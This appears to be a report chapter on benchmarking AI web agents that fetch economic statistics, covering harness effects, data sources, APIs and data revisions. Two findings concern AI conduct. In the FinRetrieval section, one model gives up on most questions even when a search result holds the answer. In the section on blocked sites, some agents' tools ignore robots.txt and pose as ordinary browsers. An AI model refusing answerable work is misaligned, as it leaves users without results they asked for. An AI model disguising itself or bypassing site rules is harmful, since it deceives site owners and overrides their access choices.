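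How often a site refuses an agent depends partly on the browser software. In tests reported in *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), sites refused agents on 5.3% to 8.1% of 1,902 landing pages, about the same rate as for other automated browsers. The rates differed more on inner pages. Among those protected by Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, sites refused a standard automated version of the Chromium browser on 21.6% of pages and the agents on 1% or less. Economic data are usually several clicks from the home page, so a test that opens only home pages would miss much of this problem.

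Crashes add further noise. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used BrowserGym and allowed up to ten retries after a failure, but crashed browsers and lost connections still affected one or two tasks per model on WebArena.

### How much the harness changes the score

Liu and Quan also reran o4-mini on all 360 tasks with one setting changed at a time.

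| Change | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 9.0 |
| Raw HTML instead of the accessibility tree | 36.7% | 9.6 |
| Several actions allowed per step | 41.9% | 7.4 |
| No positions for page elements | 43.6% | 8.6 |
| No screenshot | 44.7% | 8.9 |
| No history of earlier steps | 45.8% | 7.8 |
| No written reasoning | 46.9% | 8.9 |
| Numbered labels drawn on the screenshot | 47.2% | 8.7 |
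| Agent criticises its action before taking it | 47.5% | 8.6 |
| Agent writes and revises a plan | 49.4% | 9.9 |

The largest effect came from replacing the accessibility tree with raw HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. With raw HTML, o4-mini completed 37 fewer tasks and scored 36.7%, below the 38.6% that Claude Sonnet 4 scored with the tree. Giving the two models different views of the page could therefore have reversed their ranking.

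Most of the other changes had small effects. With planning, the agent solved nine more tasks, but each version was run only once, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Without screenshots, it solved only eight fewer tasks, even though nine of the 64 failures involved charts or diagrams. Perhaps many of the charts had a table nearby, or o4-mini was too poor at reading charts for the screenshots to help much. Allowing several actions per step saved time, but the agent solved 18 fewer tasks, possibly because a page can change after the first action and make the next one wrong.

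Screenshots matter far more when the work is partly visual. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) used the same BrowserGym and AgentLab software for 110 tasks in which agents gather information on the web and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. On an average task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.6% of the checks when given only the accessibility tree and 39.1% when also given screenshots. The same model passed 64.7% in Comet, Perplexity's commercial AI browser.

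Comet, the best system Gill and colleagues tested, fully completed only 2.7% of the tasks. It passed about two thirds of the checks on retrieving information but was weaker on layout and structure. Its errors included wrongly applied spreadsheet formulas and badly structured tables, which matter to an economist who wants a usable dataset and not just a number.

Screenshots are a poor substitute for the text of a page. Yin and colleagues found that three models scored 21 to 51 percentage points lower on normal websites with only screenshots than with a text version of the page. The screenshot test also used a different harness, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop.

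For these reasons, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* recommends reporting a browsing score with what the agent saw, which actions it could take, how many attempts it had and what it could remember. Reported this way, EconWebArena's best-known result is 46.9% for o4-mini with an accessibility tree, screenshots, 30 steps and one action per step.

### Giving the agent written procedures

An economist who updates a dataset every month visits the same pages each time, but a benchmark agent starts every task from scratch. Quan and Liu tested whether agents would do better with written instructions based on earlier successful runs. They collected 50 successful runs on EconWebArena's original tasks and had OpenAI's GPT-5 turn each one into a procedure with placeholders for details such as the date and country. Each procedure covers when to use it, which steps to follow, how to check the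 result and what to do if a step fails.

Much of the economic knowledge in the procedures is in their checks. For example, the procedure for European Central Bank exchange rates includes a check of whether the rate is quoted per euro or per unit of the other currency. An agent that inverted the rate of 1.0478 dollars per euro would report 0.9544, which looks plausible too. The procedure also includes a warning against using the previous day's rate when the requested date isn't a business day.

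In the first experiment, a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, attempted 100 variants of the 50 original tasks. It tried each variant three times with the procedure that matched the task and three times without it. It succeeded in 49.3% of runs with the procedure and 41.0% without. When it succeeded both ways, it needed 2.4 fewer steps on average with the procedure.

The procedure turned 46 failures into successes but also 21 successes into failures. Gan and colleagues similarly found that written guidance raised GPT-5.5's corrected total on WebArena-Lite from 57 to 63 of 165 tasks but made the model fail some that it had previously solved. No run succeeded under any condition on 32 of Quan and Liu's 100 variants.

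The full record of a successful run was much less useful than the procedure written from it. When Quan and Liu gave the agent the raw record, with only the answer removed, success fell to 7.0%, and the agent tended to stop early, after about eight steps. The record contained many details from the old task, but it also differed from the procedure in length and format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop.

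The second experiment used all 360 tasks, with one run each, and the agent no longer received the right procedure automatically.

| Help given to gpt-5-mini | 150 tasks with a matching procedure | 210 other tasks | All 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| All 50 procedures | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Five that looked most relevant | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five at random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
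| One, described as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% | 25.8% |

Giving the agent all 50 procedures cut its overall success from 28.1% to 11.4%, and success fell even on tasks for which the library contained the right procedure. Giving it only five that looked relevant avoided most of the harm but brought almost no overall benefit. It helped a little on tasks with a matching procedure and hurt a little on the rest. Telling the agent it could ignore a procedure didn't prevent the harm on tasks without a match. Quan and Liu saw runs in which a roughly relevant procedure kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress.

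The procedures are therefore most promising for routine work. Someone who collects the same twenty series every month can store one procedure for each series and give the agent only the one it needs. A new question on an unfamiliar site has no matching procedure, yet the agent needs the most help with such tasks. Without any procedures, gpt-5-mini solved 44.0% of the tasks related to an earlier success but only 16.7% of the others.

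An earlier success on a task also did not guarantee a later one. An agent had solved all 50 original tasks when Quan and Liu collected the procedures, but in the later run without help, gpt-5-mini solved 21 of them.

### Comparing 28.1% with 46.9%

The 28.1% that gpt-5-mini scored without help is 18.8 percentage points below o4-mini's result from May 2025, although the 360 tasks are the same. The two tests differed in several ways:

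- **Model.** One used gpt-5-mini and the other o4-mini.
- **Date and websites.** The later agent used live sites that may since have moved pages, redesigned menus or started blocking automated browsers. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which 12% of a sample of web tasks stopped working within a year.
- **Actions per step.** The later agent could take several actions per step and the earlier one only one. This option lowered o4-mini's score by five points in 2025.
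- **Checking the source.** In 2025 the answer had to include an address on the required domain. Quan and Liu describe the condition as the browser finishing on that domain.
- **Reference answers.** Quan and Liu corrected four that had changed at the source. Four tasks can move the score by at most 1.1 points.

Neither study separated the effects of these factors, so the comparison isn't evidence that newer models are worse at finding economic data, nor does it measure how much the websites have changed. Comparisons within each study are more informative because the model and harness stayed the same while the procedures varied.

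These appear to be the latest EconWebArena scores. Liu and Quan's project page lists only the results from May 2025, and gpt-5-mini is far from the strongest model of late 2026, so the figures don't show what current agents can do. On WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues measured 25.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a BrowserGym harness, far below the 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. An economist today would be choosing among combinations of model and harness like the second.

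## Websites, databases and the choice of data source

An economist who gives data work to an agent also has to choose a source for the figures. In EconWebArena, Liu and Quan make this choice in advance by naming a publisher in every question, starting the agent on its website and requiring a link to that site in the answer. For a question about British inflation in March 2025, the publisher is the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the answer is 3.4.

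### What naming the website decides

There are good reasons to name the site in a benchmark task. In the original WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday tasks, an agent that got stuck on the start page could try another website or a search engine, so the same task could be easy in one run and hard in the next. Akkil and colleagues' revised version names the site in every task and fails an agent that finishes elsewhere. They also consider this more realistic, because companies often restrict software to approved websites. Economists face similar restrictions when, for example, a contract specifies which price index to use.

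Naming the publisher also steers the agent towards primary sources. Liu and Quan point out that search engines often lead to secondary sources, which can introduce errors in precision or units. Secondary sources did cause errors in Wang and colleagues' LiveSearch. But the check only requires the right domain to appear in the answer, so an agent could copy the figure 3.4 from a newspaper, add a link to the ONS and pass.

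In EconWebArena, the agent never has to decide which publisher to use, so its score doesn't show whether it knows where to look. FinFIRST, by contrast, includes an agent's sources in its grading. EconWebArena also rejects correct figures that come from another official site.

### Germany's two unemployment rates

An economist looking for Germany's unemployment rate for September 2026 could find two figures, 6.4% from the Federal Employment Agency and 4.1% from the Federal Statistical Office. Both follow from the agency's press release *Arbeitsmarkt im Oktober 2026* (2026), which quotes the statistical office's September rate and reports that the agency's own rate fell 0.1 points to 6.3% in October.

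The two bodies count different people:

| | Federal Employment Agency | Federal Statistical Office |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Counts people registered as unemployed | Estimates from a household survey |
| Work allowed | Up to 15 hours a week | None, not even one hour a week |
| Job search | Registered and available for placement | Looked for work in the past four weeks, could start within two |
| Rate, May 2026 | 6.3% | 3.7% |
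| Rate, September 2026 | 6.4% | 4.1% |

Someone who works ten hours a week and has registered to find a job with more hours is unemployed under the agency's definition but employed under the statistical office's. A student who is looking for evening work but hasn't registered is unemployed under the statistical office's definition but not the agency's. The statistical office uses the International Labour Organization (ILO) definition, which most countries use for international comparisons.

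The difference is more than a million people. In January 2026, the agency counted 3,085,000 unemployed, according to its *Labour market in January 2026* (2026). The statistical office's figure was 1.75 million, as the Turkish trade ministry reported in *The Seasonally Adjusted Unemployment Rate Remained Unchanged At 4.0% In January 2026* (2026). Only the statistical office's figure is seasonally adjusted, but this explains little of the gap, since the winter break added just 177,000 to the agency's count that month.

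Both rates can be right because they measure different things. An economist comparing Germany with France needs the ILO rate, and one studying the workload of German job centres needs the registered rate. One rate can't be converted into the other by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between them varies. It was 2.6 points in May, according to the agency's *The labour market in June 2026* (2026), and 2.3 points in September. Over those four months, the registered rate rose by 0.1 points and the ILO rate by 0.4, so the choice of source also affects how much the labour market seems to have worsened.

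A hypothetical EconWebArena task about September names the statistical office, and its reference answer is 4.1 with a link to the office's website. An agent that returned the agency's 6.4 would rightly fail, because the question specified the other source. But an agent that returned 4.1 with a link to the agency's press release would also fail, although the number is correct and a German federal body published it.

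A question that names the publisher can still have more than one answer. On 27 November 2026, the Federal Employment Agency released its figures for that month. Xinhua's *German jobless rate edges down to 6.2 pct in November* (2026) used the raw figures and reported that unemployment had fallen by 19,000 to 2.936 million. A Hungarian report, Ancsy's *Németországban 6,4 százalékon stagnált a munkanélküliség novemberben* (2026), used the seasonally adjusted rate in its headline, an unchanged 6.4%, and gave a rise in unemployment of 9,000 to 3.025 million. The agency also publishes an underemployment rate, which includes people in labour market programmes. In November 2025 it was 7.4%, against an unemployment rate of 6.1%, according to the agency's *The labour market at a glance*.

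A benchmark question therefore has to specify the measure as well as the publisher. Liu and Quan's question on British inflation specifies CPIH, an index that includes the housing costs of owner-occupiers and rose by 3.4% in the year to March 2025. The better-known CPI, which the Bank of England targets, rose by 2.6%. Both are on the ONS website. The agent has to find the index named in the question, but an economist who wanted "British inflation" would have to know that there are two indices and choose one.

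### FinRetrieval: one set of questions, with and without a database

Structured data access means getting figures through a database interface (API) instead of reading web pages. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave agents the same 500 questions with and without this access to measure how much it helps. The questions are about companies rather than economies, but each requires a single published number, as in EconWebArena. For example, one answer is the value of the raw materials and supplies that the German chemical company Covestro held at the end of 2020 (€537 million).

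The figures come from Daloopa, a company that extracts data from the reports of more than 4,000 listed firms. Kim and Huang drew data points at random, with about half from companies outside the United States. For each data point, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a question from the database entry and a screenshot of the original document. GPT-5.2 marked the agents' answers and accepted equivalent units, such as $1.5 billion for $1,500 million.

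All 14 configurations could search the web. Eight also had three database tools: one to find a company, one to list its available data series and one to fetch values for a given period. "Reasoning" in the table means the model's extended reasoning mode was on (or, for Gemini, set to high).

| Model | Web search | Web search, reasoning | Database | Database, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 19.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
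| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 81.8% | 86.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning came last on web search, 49 points behind Gemini. When both agents could query the same database, Claude came first with 454 correct answers to Gemini's 453, a lead too small to show that it was better. Someone who had chosen between the two by their web search scores would have ruled out Claude for a job it could do just as well as Gemini.

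Kim and Huang give two causes for Claude's low web score. The first is that it gave up on 55% of the questions without committing to an answer, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. In one example, a search result contained the quarterly revenue that the question was about, but Claude replied that it couldn't verify the figure from primary sources and recommended the company's investor relations page. The second is that Claude searched an average of 12.3 times per question, compared with 4.1 for Gemini, and some of its searches ran into the two-minute time limit.

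The second cause is the search tool, which gave Claude only short excerpts from web pages. Many of the figures were in tables inside PDF documents, and an excerpt rarely includes the right cell. Kim and Huang write in their main text that Google's and OpenAI's tools could open full pages and read PDFs, but in their appendix they write that all the models were limited to excerpts. They attribute about 35 points of Claude's 71-point gap to giving up and 36 to the tool, without showing how they calculated the split.

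Giving up isn't always a fault. An economist may well prefer a blank cell to a wrong number, but the benchmark scores both as zero. If the rates above apply to the runs with reasoning, the results on web search break down roughly as follows:

| | Correct | Gave up | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 55% | 25% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | under 1% | 30% | 70% |
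| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 8% | 21% | 77% |

Claude would have put slightly fewer wrong figures into a spreadsheet than Gemini, but left far more gaps. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, so it often answered when it should have left a gap. That fits the second explanation, because a model that is given only excerpts has little to check its answer against.

Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and they disclose this. Their design also favours the database because the reference answers come from it, so agents that could query it always had access to the right answer. An agent on the web might find a figure that the reporting company had later restated, or one that followed a slightly different definition. Kim and Huang reviewed every failure in the database runs by hand and corrected 13 marking errors, but they don't report a similar review of the web runs.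 If the marking was equally reliable there, a review would have added only about two points to Claude's score.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) found a much smaller advantage on simulated online shops. Agents that used an API or a searchable index of the shops' pages beat agents that browsed the pages by an average of 9 points on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong results. The size of the advantage probably depends on how hard the pages are to read and how good the browsing tool is. The web tools in FinRetrieval are also about a year old. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes tests from autumn 2026 in which Anthropic's API fetched whole pages, so Claude's 19.8% is weak evidence of how current agents perform.

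Even with the database and reasoning, Claude got 46 questions wrong, 29 of which involved the wrong period. Daloopa labels the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while Claude looked under 2023. Another nine errors involved the wrong series, such as gross instead of net production. As in the German example, the agent easily found an official-looking number that measured something else.

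### How economists get official data

Economists who need more than a few figures rarely copy them from web pages. FRED alone holds over 800,000 series from more than 100 organisations. Its users made more than a billion API requests and 35 million website visits in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Forging Economic Data Partnerships with FRED* (2025). The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one script can send thousands of requests, but they suggest that a test that only lets agents click through web pages omits a very common way of getting economic data.

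An API request consists of a few codes. For FRED, a user supplies a series code, such as UNRATE for the American unemployment rate, and a date range. The World Bank's API takes a country code and an indicator code. It has one indicator for unemployment as countries measure it and another for an estimate modelled on the ILO definition, so a user still has to choose between definitions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, stores its data in tables with several dimensions, and a request has to specify the country, period, age group, sex and unit, among other dimensions. Many economists use packages for R, Python or Stata that send these requests for them, and FRED also has an add-in for Excel.

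The St. Louis Fed has been adding official sources to this system. The Federal Reserve Board made FRED the main outlet for its own data in 2024, and the Census Bureau has worked with FRED's staff to publish a new annual business survey there. These partnerships were meant for people and programmers, but agents that can write code benefit too. The *Federal Reserve Economic Data MCP Server*, a connector built for agents, gives them access to every FRED series through three tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. The connector is an independent open-source project that the Federal Reserve doesn't endorse, so a research department would have to check that it passes on the figures unchanged.

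Access to an official API doesn't guarantee correct figures. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs that fetch data from Eurostat's API. The 30 tasks cover areas such as unemployment, prices and energy, and more than half require a calculation or a ranking. Necula ran each task three times under four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the dataset, filters, values, unit and structure were all right.

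| What the model received | Correct | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Task and name of the dataset | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also up to two retries, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Also up to two retries, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description mainly reduced filtering errors, such as selecting the wrong population group, from 39 of the 90 runs to four. The retries mostly fixed technical faults. Before Necula allowed retries, 21 of the 90 programs had failed to run, 15 of them because a safety check rejected a module they tried to import. Error messages did not change the number of correct answers, so a second attempt seems to have been enough without them.

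Even with retries, more than a fifth of the programs ran without any warning and gave an answer that Necula marked wrong. Not all of these answers would have misled an economist. Of the 21 in the runs with error messages, nine had the wrong structure, six had the wrong unit, and six had the wrong filters or values. Some unit errors are serious, though, such as confusing percentage points with percent. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%.

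Necula named the dataset in every task, just as Liu and Quan name the website. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would choose the right unemployment series by itself. It does show that economic knowledge still matters when no browser is involved, since all 39 wrong filters were mistakes about what to request.

### Figures that no API provides

Liu and Quan built their benchmark around websites because many official sources have no API, and the APIs that exist differ in format and coverage from country to country. Publishing data through an API costs money. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* describes the same problem for online shops. Agents work better with APIs, but someone has to develop and maintain them, so many sites may never offer one.

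Data from private sources can be especially hard to get through an API, because a private company has less reason than a statistical office to build a free one. For example, one EconWebArena task is to find the number of unsold used vehicles in the United States at the end of March 2025, according to Cox Automotive, an automotive services and software company (2.14 million). An economist studying car prices might want that number. Official bodies also put some figures in the text of press releases. According to the German employment agency's release for October 2026, for instance, firms gave notice of short-time work, in which they cut hours instead of jobs, for 22,000 people between 1 and 26 October.

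An agent may also need to browse to use an API well. For example, the explanation of why two German unemployment rates differ is usually on a methodology page or in a footnote, not in the series itself. An agent that fetches the series without reading the explanation lacks context, much as Claude Sonnet 5 did without the description of Eurostat's codes.

For these reasons, Liu and Quan suggest that future agents should combine browsing with API requests where possible. An economist could estimate how much each skill matters for a project by listing the data series it needs. If 90 of 100 series are in FRED or Eurostat, an agent's browsing score matters for the other ten and for any documentation. The score matters a great deal if most of the series are in press releases from small statistical offices.

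### When a site turns the agent away

Some of o4-mini's failures on EconWebArena happened because a site blocked the agent or didn't load. Whether an agent can access a site depends on more than its skill. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* compared how the web tools of several AI companies request pages. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists pages that automated visitors should not visit. Anthropic's tool requested this file before 99.9% of its page requests, and OpenAI's and xAI's tools didn't request it at all. xAI's tool also identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac. If a statistical office used the file to keep out AI agents, an agent that followed the rules would score zero on that site's tasks, while one that ignored them might pass and get a higher score partly because it broke the rules.

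The browser also affects how often sites refuse access. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, two agents were refused about equally often on the same pages, but refusal rates for ordinary automated browsers varied widely. On inner pages protected by Cloudflare, sites refused standard Chromium 21.6% of the time, Firefox about 15%, and one variant of Chromium 1.7%. Switching browsers between two tests could therefore change the score even if the model stayed the same.

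Blocked pages are also easy to miscount. Between 17% and 24% of the pages the agents visited contained traces of a bot check, but sites blocked the agents on very few of them. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), which measured blocking on 10,000 websites, also distinguishes between having a detection script and acting on it. A site may also let an automated visitor in but show it different content. For economic data, that could be worse than a refusal, since the agent might return a wrong figure without any sign of a problem.

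Blocking can reverse a ranking. For example, agents A and B might attempt 100 tasks, 15 of which are on sites that block A but not B.

| | 85 tasks open to both | 15 tasks closed to A | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 68 (80%) | 0 | 68% |
| Agent B | 62 (73%) | 13 (87%) | 75% |

B scores higher overall, but A scores higher on the 85 tasks that both can access. A is therefore the better choice for economists if it can access all the sources they need. Excluding the blocked tasks from A's score but not from B's would also be unfair, because in this case those tasks were easier than the rest. A fair comparison uses both agents' scores on the 85 shared tasks and reports the number of blocked tasks separately.

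Akkil and colleagues let a person solve CAPTCHAs because they consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past them. Liu and Quan suggest saved copies of pages or an API as a fallback. Each of these solutions changes what the score measures. With saved copies, the agent still has to find and read the figure, but the score no longer reflects whether it could reach the live site. With an API, the agent has to write a correct request. Necula's results are a better guide than a browsing score to how often it will succeed at that.

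## Correct answers when economic data change

Statistical offices revise their figures as better information comes in, so an economist who sends the same request to an official database twice, a month apart, can get two different numbers. Economists call the version of a series available on a given date its vintage. If a benchmark uses stored reference answers, an agent can find the right figure and still fail because the stored one is older.

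### Five parts of a GDP figure

On 25 June 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reported that the American economy had grown by 2.1% in the first quarter. The number is hard to use unless you know its definition, unit, seasonal adjustment, period and vintage. The table shows what an agent could return if it got one of these wrong. Every number except the 2.5%, which came later, is in the June release, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

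| Part | For the figure of 2.1% | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Real GDP, which excludes price changes | 5.8% (GDP in current dollars) or 1.2% (real gross domestic income, which adds up incomes instead of output) |
| Unit | Percentage change at an annual rate | 0.5% (the change over the quarter itself) |
| Seasonal adjustment | Adjusted for the usual pattern of the year | A change that mixes growth with normal winter effects |
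| Period | January to March 2026 | 0.5% (October to December 2025) |
| Vintage | Third estimate | 2.0%, 1.6% or 2.5% |

An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth of about 0.52% in one quarter is an annual rate of 1.0052⁴ − 1 = 2.1%. The number 0.5 appears twice in the table with different meanings, so an agent that returned it might have misread either the unit or the period.

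A careful question can settle all five parts, but EconWebArena's fixed dates settle only the period.

### Four estimates of one quarter

BEA first estimated GDP growth at 2.0% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) and lowered the figure four weeks later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). After the June estimate, BEA revised the figure again on 30 September, the day of its annual update of the national accounts.

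| Release date | Growth in the first quarter | Main reason for the change | Days as the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 2.0% | – | 28 |
| 28 May | 1.6% | Lower investment and consumer spending | 28 |
| 25 June | 2.1% | Lower imports, which BEA subtracts from GDP | 97 |
| 30 September | 2.5% | Annual update | – |

Suppose a benchmark's creators wrote a question about this growth rate on 30 April, with 2.0 as the reference answer. An agent that gave the latest figure would have passed until 28 May and failed from then on, while an agent that relied on the old April press release would still have passed. If they had stored 2.1 in June, that answer would have stayed correct until the end of September.

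Checking the web address doesn't help, because all four figures are on BEA's site. The June release carries a note that its links will later lead to newer data and the original data will move to an archive. So an agent could read 2.1% in the text, follow a link to the table and find 2.5%.

A grader that accepted all four estimates would have to allow answers up to half a point from 2.0. It would then wrongly accept figures from two other series, 1.7 (the average growth of real GDP and real gross domestic income in the June release) and 2.4 (the May estimate of growth in private domestic demand).

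Mixing vintages can also reverse a conclusion. BEA first estimated growth of 1.5% for the second quarter of 2026, kept that figure in August and raised it to 2.2% in September. An agent that saved the first-quarter figure in May and the second-quarter figure in October would have 1.6% and 2.2%, so growth would seem to have picked up. But every release that covered both quarters showed growth slowing, from 2.1% to 1.5% in the summer data and from 2.5% to 2.2% in the September data. A benchmark that scores each number separately could mark both of the agent's answers correct without detecting that they come from different vintages.

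The simplest way to keep an answer correct is to name the data release in the question. For example, BEA's second estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 will always be 1.6%. The alternative is to ask for the latest figure and keep updating the reference answer. EconWebArena has needed little updating so far, partly because many of its tasks concern exchange rates, policy rates and share prices, whose published values are rarely revised. Quan and Liu corrected four of its 360 answers.

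### Why a forecaster needs the old figure

When the St. Louis Fed updates a series in its FRED database, it keeps the previous version, or vintage, in an archive called ALFRED, as the FRED Blog's *Discover econ history with FRASER and ALFRED* (2024) explains. A user chooses an "as-of" date and gets the series as it stood on that day.

The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* uses US employment in September 2017 as an example. Hurricanes Harvey and Irma had just hit Texas and Florida, and the first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs. The next two releases showed gains of up to 38,000. A historian who wants to know whether national employment fell that month should use the revised data, but one who wants to judge what the Federal Reserve decided that October should use the loss of 33,000, because officials saw that figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Archival FRED* lists studying past policy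 decisions, reproducing research and building forecasting models among the uses of old vintages of data.

A forecaster needs old vintages of the data to test a method fairly. To test whether a method could have predicted second-quarter growth on 1 June 2026, the forecaster has to use 1.6% for first-quarter growth. BEA published the 2.5% figure four months later, so using it might make the method look better than it would have been in practice.

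The forecaster also has to decide which vintage, or published version, of a figure to predict. BEA first put GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A forecast of 3.5% would have been more accurate than one of 4.2% by the first estimate, but less accurate by the second. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes naming the vintage being forecast and estimating the uncertainty about the first release separately from the uncertainty about its later revision.

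Some old vintages are not worth using because they contain errors. In January 2021, a release of the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index contained a spike of 300%, which the publisher corrected the next day. A reference answer stored from that release would have been wrong from the start.

A language model's memory is an unreliable source of past economic data. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, without web access, for American statistics going back to the Second World War. The model recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately but missed many of the swings in GDP growth. Its GDP figures mixed first estimates with revised ones, even when the researchers asked for only one kind. They suggest that the model's training text often doesn't make clear whether a number is a first estimate or a revision. The model also tended to treat some statistics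 as already available on dates before their release.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024. Newer models may remember more, but they also learn from text that mixes data vintages. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) offers a simple check for forecasts. A researcher gives a model the same statistics twice and changes only the supposed forecast date. If the forecast changes, something other than the supplied data has influenced it.

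### An error that stayed in the British data

The ONS reported in May 2025 that consumer prices, as measured by the CPI, had risen by 3.5% in the year to April. On 5 June it announced that this figure was too high because the Department for Transport had supplied data that overstated how many vehicles were subject to first-year rates of vehicle excise duty. In its correction notice, the ONS (2025) put the correct CPI rate at 3.4%, and the correct rate for CPIH, the broader index, at 4.0% rather than the published 4.1%.

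The ONS didn't revise the published figures, in line with its revisions policy, but it used the correct data from May onwards. An archive of past data releases wouldn't help here, because the official series has never contained the corrected figure. The answer is 3.5% for a contract linked to the published CPI, but 3.4% is better for a study of how fast prices actually rose.

An agent that relied on news reports could easily get the UK inflation rate for April 2025 wrong. In *UK inflation CPI rate for April revealed to be INCORRECT*, O'Donnell (2025) wrote for GB News that the ONS had revised the rate to 3.4%. An agent that repeated this would fail a question whose reference answer was the official figure, 3.5%. An agent that downloaded the official series would pass without noticing that the figure is about 0.1 points too high. The most useful answer would give 3.5% and warn about the error,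 but an exact-match grader would give no extra credit for the warning.

The error also affects calculations that start from April. The published CPI for that month was 138.180, and the correct value was 138.013. If prices rose by exactly 3% over the following year, the index would reach 138.013 × 1.03 = 142.153. The rise measured from the published value would be 142.153 / 138.180 − 1 = 2.9%. A researcher could retrieve both index values correctly and still understate inflation by about 0.1 percentage points.

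### LiveSearch: questions with a new answer every day

LiveSearch, Wang and colleagues' financial benchmark from October 2026, updates its reference answers. Each question comes with a program that fetches the reference answer and a rule for comparing the agent's answer with it. The question's wording never changes and uses expressions such as "the most recent trading day" instead of calendar dates. Every day, the software changes the dates in the program's request and saves a dated copy of the result. An agent's answer from 14 September is therefore always marked against that day's reference answer.

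Wang and colleagues built their questions from the data. Their software called the service's tools and listed the values it could extract. A language model then screened these candidates and phrased them as questions. This produced 3,320 questions, from which they drew 153 to study how answers change. About 110 of these have an answer on any given day. For example, a question about block trades (large trades, usually negotiated privately) has no answer on a day without any.

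From 14 to 16 September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed at least once. Wang and colleagues found that an agent repeating the previous day's reference answers would have failed 66 of the 109 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. A leaked or memorised answer key would therefore be of little use after a day, whereas a model that had memorised EconWebArena's reference answers could pass without opening a browser.

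Economic statistics go out of date much more slowly than market data. Of the 76 changes, 71 came from the 81 questions about share prices, trading volumes and company valuations. Only five answers changed among the other 28 questions, and answers about macroeconomic interest rates hardly changed. For a benchmark about GDP, inflation and unemployment, updating the answers after each official release would usually be enough.

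Even in LiveSearch, an old answer can become correct again. When Wang and colleagues compared the answers from 14 September with those of the next two days, four of the old answers were wrong on the 15th but right again on the 16th. Rounding can also hide changes. One Hong Kong share fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, a drop of 2.6%, but the reference answer was 0.04 on all three days.

### What "latest" means

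Wang and colleagues distinguish three dates. The benchmark date is the day for which someone asks the question. The query cutoff is the last date the program includes in its request. The observation period is the day, month or quarter the returned figure describes. The table shows how these differed for three questions with a benchmark date of 16 September 2026.

| Question | Query cutoff | Observation period |
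|---|---|---|
| Latest price of an American share | 15 September | 15 September |
| Latest trading volume of a Hong Kong share (50,000) | 16 September | 15 September |
| Chinese bank deposit rate (1.30%) | 16 September | 15 January |

For American shares, the program stops at the last completed trading session. The request for the Hong Kong share ran to 16 September, but the service's latest observation was from 15 September. The deposit rate was eight months old but still the latest, so an agent that rejected it as out of date would have been wrong.

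The distinction also explains why 33 answers stayed the same over the three days. For 17 of them, a newer observation gave the same answer, and the other 16 had no newer observation. An unchanged answer therefore isn't evidence that the daily update failed.

Revised data have a vintage, the date on which a particular version was available, as well as the period they describe. A query cutoff normally limits the periods a database returns, not the vintage. If an economist today requested GDP growth from FRED with a cutoff of 31 May 2026, the first-quarter figure would be 2.5%, not the 1.6% available on that day. Getting the 1.6% requires an as-of date in ALFRED. An agent that confused the cutoff with the as-of date could fill a forecasting test with figures published after the forecast date, even though every row covered the right period.

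### Scores and errors with ordinary web search

The agents in LiveSearch could search the web and open pages, but they could not access the data service that supplied the reference answers. The labels in brackets are the models' reasoning settings.

| Correct answers | Model |
|---|---|
| 76.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| 76.2% | Claude Opus 5 (Max) |
| 74.5% | GPT-6 Astra (Max), Step 5 Preview (High) |
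| 73.3% | GLM-5.3 (Max) |
| 70.9% | Kimi K3 (Max) |

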